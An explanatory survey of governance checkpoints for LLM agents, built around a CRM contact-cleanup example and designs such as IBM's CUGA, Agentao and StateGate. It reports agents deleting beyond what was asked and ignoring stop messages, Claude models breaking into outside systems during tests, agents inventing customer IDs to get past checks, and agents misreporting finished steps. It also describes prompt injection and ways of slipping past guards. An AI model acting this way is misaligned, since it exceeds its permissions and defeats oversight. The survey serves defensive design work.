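# Governance checkpoints in general-purpose LLM agents

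## How an agent works through a task, and what a checkpoint is

A general-purpose LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works out how to carry out a task described in ordinary language. The model acts through tools, which are functions such as a database query, a payment or a shell command. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of these functions with particular values. The model chooses its calls as the task unfolds, so the same agent may take different steps each time it runs the same task. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) conclude in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that nobody can verify such a system's behaviour before it starts work, because there is no single behaviour to verify.

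Organisations therefore build checks into the agent's work. A governance checkpoint is a fixed point in an agent's planning or execution where software, a second model or a person applies a policy to stop or steer what the agent does.

One example will serve throughout. A company has connected an agent to its customer relationship management system (CRM), the database where sales staff keep customers' details. The sales manager types, "Tidy up our customer contacts." The agent has tools to search, edit, merge and delete contacts, and one to send email. Searching doesn't change the database. The other tools make state-changing calls, meaning calls that alter something outside the agent, and a mistake in one of these calls can lose the company a customer.

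### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The contacts agent would work in much the same way. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools and the manager's sentence, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, such as a search for contacts that share an email address. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the history and sends the whole history back. The model then proposes a merge, the harness runs it, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user without another tool call.

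The model only produces text, so no contact is deleted from the database until the harness runs the call the model proposed. Other software can intervene between the proposal and the execution, and most of the stronger checks depend on this.

The history grows with every call, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. When the history passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter list of items. If compaction drops an instruction, the model no longer receives it.

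### Choosing each step, or planning first

Many agents decide one step at a time, a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between written reasoning and action. *ReAct* expands the agent's set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context the model uses to choose its next step. A model prompted this way, with one or two worked examples, beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a household text game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site.

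Each result can change the agent's next step, which is both a strength and a weakness of the pattern. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of failed attempts at a question-answering test. In 23% of them, a search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover. In another 47%, the model's reasoning went wrong, sometimes because it kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

The alternative is to plan first. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent with two parts, a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a strong model, turns the request into a structured list of steps, each of which may name the tool it needs. The executor carries out the list and can be a smaller model, ordinary code, or a ReAct agent that handles one step at a time. Some designs add a verifier, a person or program that inspects the plan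 before the executor starts. Planning first suits long tasks whose steps depend on each other, and it needs fewer calls to the expensive model, but the agent can't correct a flawed plan during execution unless the design allows replanning.

For the contacts task, a plan might be to find duplicates, merge them, list contacts with no activity for two years, and email the manager a summary. Someone can read this plan before the agent acts, whereas a pure ReAct agent writes no plan beforehand. Some products combine the two approaches. Codex, for example, works step by step but also has a built-in tool that the model uses to update a written plan as it goes.

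### Where a check could sit

Six points on the contacts task could hold a checkpoint.

| Point | What a check can examine or change | On the contacts task |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's words, before the model acts on them | Refuse a request to wipe the whole database |
| Plan | The proposed steps, if the agent writes them down | Question a step that deletes inactive customers |
| Prompt | The instructions and tool descriptions that the model will read | Add "archive inactive contacts, do not delete them" |
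| Tool call | The exact tool and values, before the harness runs the call | Hold a deletion that covers 212 named contacts |
| Tool result | The data coming back, before the model reads it | Flag a contact's notes field that contains instructions to the agent |
| Final answer | The message to the user | Remove customers' phone numbers from the summary |

A check on the request comes early and uses few resources, but it has very little information to work with. "Tidy up" could mean correcting spelling or deleting a fifth of the database. The tool call removes this ambiguity, because the harness then has the name of the tool and the identifiers of the contacts. Checks on the result and the final answer come too late to prevent a deletion, but they can keep bad data out of the next step or private data away from the reader.

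### Gates and steering policies

A gate is a checkpoint that can stop a request, plan or action regardless of what the agent's model decides. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one on IBM's agent CUGA. When a user asks CUGA to "delete every contact in CRM", the gate ends the run before the agent receives the instruction. A steering policy adds instructions to the prompt or to tool descriptions, but the model may not follow them. The line about archiving in the table is a steering policy, while a gate holds the 212 deletions.

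Kaptein and colleagues explain why a firm instruction in the system prompt is not a gate. They define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it now proposes, and facts that the organisation tracks across all its agents, and returns the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. A prompt does not compute that function. An agent instructed to "never send emails without approval" will propose fewer unapproved emails, but if it does propose one, nothing in the prompt prevents the harness from sending it.

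Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, lost an instruction this way in February 2026. By her account, which Willison (2026) reposted on his weblog, she asked OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction from the history, and the agent began deleting. She messaged it several times over about three minutes to tell it to stop, without effect, and ended up running to the computer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* is also based on her report. Better compaction would make such a loss rarer, but a gate on the delete command would not have depended on the history.

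The same test applies to a less obvious case. Suppose the company gives its agent a tool called check_policy and an instruction to call it before every deletion. Even if the policy engine behind that tool is excellent, check_policy is a steering policy, because the model can skip the call. Kaptein and colleagues class this as voluntary compliance, as opposed to enforced compliance, where no action runs without passing through the engine.

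Steering is still useful alongside gates. A gate can refuse to delete a contact, but getting the agent to archive it instead takes an instruction. Steering can also lead the agent to propose fewer bad actions, so gates have fewer to block. Some gates also miss harmful sequences of actions. Ordinary access control, which lists the tools an agent may use, enforces its rule but usually ignores earlier steps. Reading the contacts and sending email may each be fine, but reading the contacts and then emailing them to an outside address is a leak. To block the leak while still allowing each action on its own, a gate has to keep track of earlier steps.

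### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent matched a pattern against the shared remote branches and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local copies. An agent could easily make the same error in the contacts task, since it could reasonably take "tidy up" to include deleting dormant customers, which might be disastrous. Anthropic finds such behaviour tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to detect.

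An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on wrong facts. It might think a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's branch is its own. The contacts agent might merge two customers who share a name.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency and international partners, gives the example of phishing emails with hidden prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the CRM, a stranger could fill in the company's web form and write in the notes field that the data assistant must export all contacts to a certain address before merging. The attack works because the loop puts instructions and data into the same history.

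How often an injection works depends heavily on the model and the wording. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models under attacks that presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for high volumes of work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. The rate for glm-4.7 rose from 28% under a crude injection to 100% under the better-disguised one. The test harness blocked any real effect, so these figures measure how often a gate would be needed to stop an attempt.

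Making the plan first removes part of this risk. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that if the planner finishes before the agent reads any outside content, a hidden instruction cannot add a step to the plan. It can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. The stranger's text could not make the contacts agent export the database, but it could end up in the summary that the manager reads and trusts.

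The last of the four reasons is a misaligned model. The standard example is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's engineers had not seen this in practice when they wrote the post. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness and a bias towards interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue, but found no goals beyond the assigned task. The fourth category now has real cases, though they look more like extreme overeagerness than a model with a secret plan.

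In all four cases, according to the auto mode post, the defence is to block the action. A gate on the tool call can stop the model from deleting 212 customers whatever the reason for the attempt. Other checkpoints are more specialised. Screening tool results for hidden instructions, for example, helps against injection but not against an overeager agent that has read only clean data.

### Complete mediation and least privilege

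Two principles behind many of these designs were set out by Saltzer and Schroeder in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice but complete mediation had not thrived.

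Agent software seems to be repeating that history. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, and of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. The usual check is of the values' format, which an attacker's account number can pass as easily as a merchant's. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default path carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The same call failed once a gate compared the account with a list that the operator had written and the model could not alter.

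In an agent, complete mediation requires that the model reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor, which decides on one request at a time. The security proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explicitly assume this. If an agent issues several calls at once, the harness has to put them in some order for the monitor.

Even with a gate on every path, some calls can go unchecked. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested his own governance system, which applies one policy at four places in the software. The policy limited a search tool to 100 results. Three of the places denied a call that asked for 10³⁰ results. The fourth, a hook in a coding agent, could not process integers of 2⁵³ or more and never consulted the policy. By default, Shaw's system failed open, meaning that it let a call through when it had no decision to act on. An agent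 could therefore get past the check by writing one very large number, unless the system was set to fail closed and refuse such calls.

Least privilege limits the damage when a check fails. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tools that its current step needs. The contacts agent would have only the search tool while it looks for duplicates, so injected text could not make it send an email during that step. A sandbox applies the same idea to the computer by creating a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. However, Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A sandbox around the contacts agent's machine would not stop a deletion made through a CRM tool running somewhere else.

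A check can make two kinds of error. A wrongful refusal (a false positive) blocks an action that the policy and the user allow, such as merging two duplicate records. A miss (a false negative) lets through an action that the check should have stopped. It is easy to reduce one kind of error if the other is ignored. For example, a gate that refuses every action has no misses but prevents the agent from doing any work. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built 50 synthetic attacks in which a call used a value from a trusted source that the user had not authorised for that purpose, such as the wrong recipient for a message. A check that looked only at where values came from missed all 50. A stricter check, modelled on an earlier research defence called CaMeL, stopped all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

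## Where checks can sit: IBM's five-checkpoint agent

IBM's open-source agent CUGA can apply policies at five points between a user's request and the final answer. Shlomov and colleagues demonstrated this policy system at a conference in San Jose in May 2026. *From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (2026) describes CUGA's planner and executor. The agent's model acts by writing short pieces of code that call the tools. InfoQ (2025) reported that IBM's public demo connects CUGA to a small CRM, so the contacts task suits it well.

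*Introducing CUGA Policies* (Marreed, Adi and colleagues) divides each policy into triggers, which are the conditions for applying it; the kind of intervention; and the content, such as instructions for the model or a message for the user. A company can write its policies as text files and change them without retraining the model or editing the agent's code.

Of the five policy types, two are gates (the Intent Guard and Tool Approval) and two steer the agent (the Playbook and the Tool Guide). The fifth, the Output Formatter, reshapes the answer after the agent finishes its work.

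| Checkpoint | What activates it | What it examines | What it changes | Can the agent's model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | A trigger that matches the request | The user's words | Ends the run and returns a prepared reply | No |
| Playbook | A trigger that matches the request or a sub-task | The words and the state of the task | Adds step-by-step instructions to the system prompt | Yes |
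| Tool Guide | A trigger, such as a topic or an available tool | The context and the tools on offer | Adds advice to tool descriptions | Yes, unless the company attaches guard code |
| Tool Approval | A listed tool in the generated code | The code that is about to run | Pauses the run for a person's decision | No |
| Output Formatter | A trigger that matches the request or the answer | The finished answer | Rewrites or replaces the answer | No, but the actions are already over |

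### Following a request through CUGA

Suppose the company runs its contacts agent on CUGA, and the sales manager types, "Tidy up our customer contacts." The Intent Guards check the request before any planning starts. Marreed and colleagues give a sample guard with the keywords "delete", "remove" and "erase". If a request contains any of these words, the guard sends the program straight to its end state and returns a prepared refusal. The agent's model never receives a blocked request, so it can't bypass the guard. The manager's request contains none of the three words, so it goes through.

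CUGA may then find a Playbook for this kind of task. The company's Playbook might include steps for merging exact duplicates, archiving inactive contacts and writing a summary. Each step can have an expected outcome and hints about tools. CUGA adds the Playbook to the system prompt only when the topic comes up, so the prompt doesn't have to include instructions for every task the company has anticipated. An optional setting uses another model call to remove steps that are no longer relevant as the conversation continues.

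Shlomov and colleagues write that Playbooks make the agent comply consistently, and CUGA's completion rate on its benchmark tasks was 15 to 38 percentage points higher with the policy system on. But a Playbook is text in a prompt, so the model could still delete the inactive contacts.

Before the model writes its code, CUGA prepares the tool descriptions the model will read, and a Tool Guide can add advice to them. One of Marreed and colleagues' samples warns against running a database deletion without a condition limiting which rows it affects. CUGA edits a copy of the description, so the advice lasts for one session and the original doesn't change.

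Since the conference paper, CUGA has added an option to attach validation code to a Tool Guide, according to its project page for version 0.4.5. The code comes from ToolGuard, which generates it from policies written in ordinary language, as Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* explains. This code adds a gate that checks a call before the tool runs. In the project page's example, it blocks a booking that exceeds the customer's membership limits. Without the code, a Tool Guide is still only advice, and the project page warns that instructions alone create no check on execution.

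The model has now written code to merge some duplicates and delete 212 contacts. Tool Approval scans the code for tools on the company's list. If the deletion tool is a match, Tool Approval pauses the run and prompts a person to confirm, optionally showing the code. The model can't skip the scan because it happens outside the model's reasoning.

The strength of this gate depends on its settings. It covers only the tools someone has listed, and the company can have it approve automatically after a delay. Marreed and colleagues' sample policy for bulk email does so after 300 seconds, so the action would go ahead even if no manager had seen the request. Another of their examples is described as rejecting automatically after five minutes, but its code makes the agent wait indefinitely. For deletions, waiting is much safer than approving automatically.

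After the agent finishes, an Output Formatter can restructure the answer, extract data from it in a fixed format, or replace it with prepared text. The first two modes use another LLM call, which can introduce errors.

### How CUGA finds the policies that apply

The policy system has four layers. The policy models layer defines which fields a policy must have. The storage layer keeps the policies in a database searchable by meaning. The policy agent layer compares the policies with the current situation and settles conflicts. The enactment layer carries out the result, for example by ending the run or changing the prompt. Because the layers are separate, a company can change a policy or swap the database without rewriting the agent.

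Every policy type except Tool Approval relies on triggers. Shlomov and colleagues list five kinds.

| Trigger | Condition | Example on the contacts task |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Certain words appear in the text | "Delete" activates an Intent Guard |
| Embedding similarity | The text is close in meaning to a sample phrase | "Clean up the client list" activates the Playbook for tidying contacts |
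| Application | The agent is working in a certain application | A Playbook applies only in the CRM |
| State | A stored value equals, contains or matches something | A flag for a finished merge activates the next Playbook |
| Tool | A certain tool is available or in use | The presence of the deletion tool activates a Tool Guide |

An embedding represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so software can measure how similar two texts are. This lets a trigger catch paraphrases. The comparison takes about 200 to 500 milliseconds, according to Marreed and colleagues, whereas a keyword check is practically instant.

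CUGA evaluates keyword triggers first and gives Intent Guards precedence over other policies. It uses this order partly for speed and partly because a keyword check gives the same result every time, so a hard prohibition triggered by a keyword doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

With embeddings, several policies may be similar enough to the request to qualify. CUGA then passes the candidates to an LLM, which returns the number of the best match, a confidence score and a justification. If the score is below a threshold (0.7 by default), CUGA discards the match. This keeps doubtful matches from activating policies, but it also means that if the LLM picks the right Intent Guard with a confidence of 0.65, CUGA drops the match and the request goes ahead. Keyword triggers reduce the reliance on probabilistic methods, as Shlomov and colleagues claim for their triggers, but a guard against paraphrases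 still depends on a model.

Fixed rules settle the other conflicts. An Intent Guard takes precedence over a Playbook, whatever priority numbers the company gave them. If two policies of the same type have equal confidence, the one with the higher priority number wins. Tool Guides don't conflict with each other, so a general warning about all tools can apply alongside a specific one about deletion.

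It is easy to write triggers that don't work as intended. A policy with several triggers activates only when all of them match, but Marreed and colleagues recommend putting a keyword trigger and an embedding trigger in the same policy to cover both exact phrases and paraphrases. A paraphrase without the keyword would not match the keyword trigger, so the policy would stay inactive. A company that wants to catch either exact phrases or paraphrases needs two separate guards.

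Keywords can also match too much, because CUGA looks for the letters anywhere in the text and ignores case. One sample guard uses the keyword "ssn" to block requests about social security numbers. As written, it would also block a request to sort contacts by a field called BusinessName, which contains the same three letters.

### Five checkpoints at four evaluation points

Shlomov and colleagues name five checkpoints but say that CUGA evaluates policies at four points: at intent analysis, at tool preparation, after code generation, and at final response generation. They don't explain how the two lists fit together, but their descriptions leave little doubt that the Intent Guard and the Playbook both act at intent analysis, the Tool Guide at tool preparation, Tool Approval after code generation, and the Output Formatter on the final response.

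CUGA needs a rule that puts guards above Playbooks because the two share a checkpoint. A request to remove old customers could match both a guard against deletion and a Playbook for cleaning up contacts. Without the rule, CUGA might help the user with a task the company has forbidden.

A company can write much the same policy as an Intent Guard or as a Playbook, but the two differ greatly in how strictly they enforce it. In one test, Shlomov and colleagues gave CUGA a policy listing the questions its tools could not answer. Their main text classes this policy as an Intent Guard, but their appendix lists it as a Playbook. An Intent Guard would have ended the run on such a question, whereas the Playbook in the appendix instructs the model to decline, which the model might not do.

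### The two demonstrations

In the first demonstration, which shows steering, a user asks a health insurer's assistant to "find primary care doctors near me". CUGA matches the request to a Playbook that lists the tools to call, in order. The agent looks up the user's active insurance to get the contract number and a brand code. It then calls a tool that translates "primary care" into 25, the insurer's internal code for that kind of doctor.

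The agent then searches for doctors, following a Tool Guide instruction to fetch every page of results. Several calls return 14 doctors in total, and CUGA limits the search to those in the user's insurance network. The agent presents the results as a table.

An agent that stopped after the first page, or left out the network filter, could still produce a tidy table of real doctors, and the user might not notice the mistake until the bill arrived. A gate against this would be hard to write because each call would look harmless on its own. A detailed procedure makes the right sequence more likely, but the model could still skip a step.

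In the second demonstration, which covers the gates, an Intent Guard blocks a request to delete every contact in the CRM. The demonstration then supposes that an attacker rewords the request so that it passes the guard, and the agent writes code that would drop a whole database. Tool Approval finds the call in the code and pauses the run, so the database is dropped only if a person approves.

Shlomov and colleagues simulate the successful rewording without giving its text, but one wouldn't be hard to find. "Clear out the CRM", for instance, contains none of the three keywords in Marreed and colleagues' sample guard. An embedding trigger might well catch that phrase, but an attacker could then try another. Tool Approval doesn't depend on the phrasing, because every successful rewording still has to end in code that calls the tool.

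A staged example like this shows that the parts work together, but not how often the guard would miss a reworded request or how often the person would approve the deletion anyway. The demonstrations also leave out the Output Formatter.

### What early and late checks have to go on

Like most checks on the request, a keyword guard takes little compute, but it only matches words. The sample guard against "delete", "remove" and "erase" would refuse the harmless question "Which contacts did we remove last month?" and let through an instruction to wipe the CRM. Adding "wipe" to the list would catch that instruction but also block more harmless requests.

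A harmless request can still lead to a harmful action. Marreed and colleagues imagine a user who asks the agent to "send a summary to the team", after which the agent writes code to email 50,000 addresses. An Intent Guard would find nothing wrong with the request. The problem first appears in the agent's code, so a check can catch it only once the code is written.

Tool Approval has access to the actual action, but the sample policies trigger it based only on the tool's name and sometimes the application. The bulk email policy therefore pauses the run whether there are 3 recipients or 50,000, and the person has to spot the difference in the code. General-purpose tools make this worse. Another sample policy requires approval for any SQL command on a production database, so a command that only counts rows would wait for a person just like one that deletes the table. ToolGuard code can make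 finer distinctions because it can examine the values in a call.

A late check may also come after the agent has already made changes. If the contacts agent merged duplicates in one piece of code and proposes the deletions in the next, a refusal stops the deletions but leaves the merges in place, so the manager is left with a half-tidied database.

It therefore makes sense to reserve Intent Guards for the few requests that a company would refuse in any wording or context, such as "Delete every contact." Later gates are better suited to actions that are fine in some amounts and disastrous in others, such as deleting some contacts, because matching keywords doesn't show whether a request would delete 2 contacts or 212.

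### Rules before every model call

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that places its checks differently and leaves the decision to the agent's model. Before every model call, a program fetches the rules that apply and adds them to the system prompt. The prompt also instructs the model to name the action it intends to take, compare it with the rules, and answer with "proceed", "self-correct" or "escalate". Escalating passes the decision to a person.

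The rules come in four layers, which cover the whole organisation, the workflow, the individual agent, and temporary situations such as a supplier failure. An action must satisfy the rules in every layer that applies, and if two layers conflict, the broader one takes precedence.

Repeating the rules keeps them from being lost during a long session. According to Apache Magpie, a project that includes guards for coding agents, a model has to retain a rule from the start of a session through forty tool calls and a compaction. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was lost in this way. Under Bandara and colleagues' design, a program would have restored it before the next call.

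The design is still a steering policy, and in tests it did not always steer the agent correctly. Bandara and colleagues ran four scenarios ten times each on agents that manage a supermarket chain's supplies. The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, with an average overhead of 0.65 seconds per action. In both failures, the agent had the correct rules in its prompt and noticed the conflict, but still reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion.

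In one failure, the agent didn't escalate a $45,000 purchase order, although the rules required a person's approval for anything above $10,000. Bandara and colleagues report that all 19 escalations in the test were justified, but that figure leaves out this missed escalation. A line of ordinary code comparing the two amounts would have caught it, and Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic layer where certainty matters. They also argue that rules inside the agent's reasoning hold up better than external enforcement, but they didn't test an external gate.

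The approach can repair an action as well as refuse it. In another scenario, an agent was about to contact a supplier that was not on the approved list. In nine of ten runs, it correctly switched to an approved one. A simple gate would have blocked the message and left the shelves empty until the agent or a person found another supplier.

### A control loop outside the model

*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes ArbiterOS, a system in which a deterministic program, rather than the model, decides what happens next. Control returns to this program, the Arbiter Loop, after every step. The loop inspects a protected record of the run, applies the policies, and only then starts the next step. A policy might require that a verification step succeed before any high-stakes tool call.

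The loop can also redirect the agent, whereas CUGA's gates end or pause a run. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that is writing a market report and drifts into irrelevant news after a broad web search. A progress check returns a failure, and the loop sends the agent to a replanning step. The model can't decline this step, as it could if a Playbook advised replanning.

The routing is deterministic, but the check it relies on may not be. For instance, another model may have to judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, and that judgement can be wrong. ArbiterOS would handle doubtful cases with a fixed rule, such as sending any result with a confidence below 0.8 to a stricter check or a person. This rule can catch a wrong judgement only if the judging model gave it low confidence.

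Checking after every step also takes time. In Xu and colleagues' illustration, verification adds 50 milliseconds and logging adds 10 to a 400-millisecond outside call, a 15% increase. They suggest running minor checks in the background, though a background check can only record a violation after it happens. They describe an architecture and report no measurements from a working system.

### Allow, prompt or deny

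Agentao, whose code is public, places its main gate at the tool call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a function that takes the tool, its values, the state of the run and the current policy, and returns one of three decisions: allow, prompt (ask for confirmation) or deny. The function runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first decision it reaches.

1. Deny the call if it breaks a built-in safety rule.
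2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Deny whatever the restrictions for this particular run forbid.
4. Apply the first matching rule set by the host, the application in which Agentao runs. The rule may allow, prompt or deny.
5. Apply the first matching rule of the chosen permission mode, such as the one that lets the agent edit files within a project.
6. If no rule has matched, prompt if the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allow.

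When rules conflict, the earlier one takes precedence. For example, if the company's CRM allows its agent to use every contact tool but the manager starts a run with a ban on deletions, the ban still applies because it comes earlier in the order. Similarly, a permission from the host overrides a denial among the mode's rules in step 5, but not the read-only ban in step 2.

Agentao's rules can depend on the values in a call as well as the tool's name. The company could allow deletions of up to five contacts, ask for approval for six to fifty, and deny anything larger. This gives finer control than Tool Approval's list of tools. When Agentao denies a call, it also sends the model a message instructing it not to attempt the same thing by other means, which attaches a steering policy to the gate. If the model tries another route anyway, the new call goes through the same six steps.

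At the final step, Agentao allows a call to a new deletion tool if the developer forgot to mark the tool as needing confirmation and no earlier rule covers it. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' statement that Agentao refuses calls when authority is ambiguous, although it does reject malformed calls and unknown tools. To catch such calls, the company would have to add a last rule of its own that denies or prompts by default.

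One of their three case studies has a subtler gap. An agent drafts replies to customers' support tickets, and the sample policy lets it send a reply only if the confidence value in the call is at least 0.9. The model proposes that value as one of the call's arguments, so it can pass the check by writing 0.95. Mellafe Zuvic's payment gate, by contrast, compared each account with a list that the model could not alter. Jin and colleagues present the threshold as an illustration and report no quantitative tests. A company that copied the policy would need to get the confidence value from another source, such as a separate model or the recorded outcomes of similar tickets.

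## Checking the plan and keeping execution to it

A gate that checks each call separately can't stop a leak that takes two permitted calls. For example, the contacts agent could read customers' confidential contract notes and then email them to a partner firm.

### A policy over the whole path

The policy function that Kaptein and colleagues define can catch the pair, because it takes earlier steps into account. In their notation, policy j is

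π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P_i = (s_1, …, s_i) is the path of completed steps, s* is the proposed action, and Σ is the organisation's shared record, which might include the kinds of data each agent has read. The function returns the probability of a violation. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce every score.

One of their sample policies covers data leaks. Each kind of data has a sensitivity label, and after each call the policy engine updates the highest label in Σ. If s* would send data outside the company, the policy returns that label divided by the top of the scale; otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the scale runs to 10 and the company labels contact names 2 and contract notes 8.

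| Proposed action | Highest label so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicate contacts | 0 | 0, because nothing leaves the company |
| Read a customer's contract notes | 2 | 0, for the same reason |
| Email a summary to a partner firm | 8 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |

If the agent had sent the same email before reading the notes, the score would have been 0.2. The engine needs only the highest label to calculate this, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path.

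The engine then combines the scores of all the policies into v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j), the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. Suppose a second policy requires a person's approval before any outside message. Until someone approves, that policy returns 1, so v = 1 − (0.2 × 0) = 1. After the manager approves, it returns 0 and v falls to 0.8. The approval doesn't change the leak policy's score, so the company still has to decide what happens at 0.8.

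These numbers are less exact than they look. The formula treats the policies as independent, so two policies that each return 0.5 for the same reason combine to 0.75. The 0.8 is a ratio of labels that somebody chose, and nobody has measured how often such emails leak anything. Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem and report no experiments.

The shared record Σ matters when two agents divide the work. If one agent reads the confidential notes and hands the email to another, the second agent's path contains no confidential read. A policy can catch this only if Σ links the two agents.

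The leak policy is also imprecise, because it scores an email by what the agent has read rather than what the email contains. The highest label never falls during a task, so once the agent has read the contract notes, every outside email scores 0.8, even a birthday greeting.

There is some evidence that blocking individual actions doesn't lead to safe results. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. Checks during the task blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The models often invented a customer's ID to get past authentication. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), interprets this as blocked agents looking for another route to the same goal, and argues for policies that cover the whole plan. It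 also notes that nobody has replicated the finding. Stronger models may well respond better to being blocked.

A path policy, like any late check, may intervene only after the agent has made other changes. If the agent writes a plan first, a check can find the read and the email in the plan before either happens.

### A verifier between planner and executor

The loosest way to govern a plan is to have a verifier inspect it once and then let the executor carry it out without further checks. In the design guide by Del Rosario and colleagues, a refiner (or the planner itself) fixes whatever the verifier flags. If the verifier is a model, they advise using a different prompt, persona or underlying model from the planner's, to make it less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

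The guide doesn't measure how well this works, but the result must depend largely on how specific the plan is. The step "remove stale contacts" could cover 2 records or 212, and no verifier can tell which from the wording.

A plan in the form of a short program leaves less room for doubt. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate such a program into a finite-state machine, where each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. An if-statement becomes two branches. A loop becomes a free choice between going round again and leaving. A model checker, which is a standard tool for verifying hardware and software, then examines every path through the machine. In its notation, a rule against the leak could read

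AG(call_outside_email ⇒ ¬confidential_read)

"AG" means "in every state on every path", so the rule forbids any path on which the agent emails an outsider after reading a confidential record. If such a path exists, the model checker returns it, and before any tool runs, the planner gets a description of the problem and a request to repair the plan.

The same notation can require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent resolves or escalates every incident ticket it opens. A gate that checks calls one at a time can't enforce such a rule, because when the agent does neither, there is no call to block.

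Nikolaou and colleagues tested the verifier on an imaginary security team's workflow. They wrote seven rules and made seven unsafe versions of a safe plan, such as one that cut a computer off from the network before anyone had approved it. The verifier rejected all seven, while a simplified baseline that checked each call separately rejected one. This difference is expected, since they chose rules that per-call checks can't easily express. In four more tests, a model wrote the plans from misleading requests, including one that told it to skip the approval because time was short. The verifier caught all the bad plans.

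Because the verifier treats loops as free choices, it will reject some safe plans. It also can't use facts that exist only when the plan runs, such as who has access to a file then.

### Gates that inspect the work, not the report

A verified plan is of little use if the agent skips half of it, which is more likely in long tasks. An agent may also report a step as done when it isn't. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) addresses these problems with gates between the phases of a task.

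StateGate runs each phase with a fresh agent that receives only that phase's instructions and tools, so it can't jump ahead. The agent may note its progress, but a separate program, the orchestrator, keeps the official record, which the agent can't edit. At the end of the phase, a validator checks the files on disk instead of relying on the agent's account. If anything is missing, the orchestrator lists it in the prompt and reruns the phase. After a set number of retries, it stops the task and issues a failure report.

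Huang and colleagues' algorithm reruns the phase without undoing anything, though they call this a rollback. This does little harm when the agent is writing analysis files. In the CRM, a second attempt at merging duplicates would start from a database the first attempt had already changed, so the company would need its own way to restore the records.

Huang and colleagues compared four set-ups for finding a hidden flaw in a program's login system. To find it, an agent had to extract the program's compiled files, turn them back into readable source code, and read the right ones.

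| Set-up | Time | Source files recovered | Files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 34.7 min | 6 | 6 | No |
| Workflow graph without gates | 55.1 min | 0 | 0 | No |
| Workflow graph with gates that trust the agent's report | 79.8 min | 25,232 | 19 | No |
| StateGate | 66.5 min | 178 | 178 | Yes |

The third row gives a reason to inspect the work. That agent recovered over 25,000 files, which would look thorough in a progress report, but analysed only 19 of them. This is one task, though, and Huang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so luck may explain part of the result.

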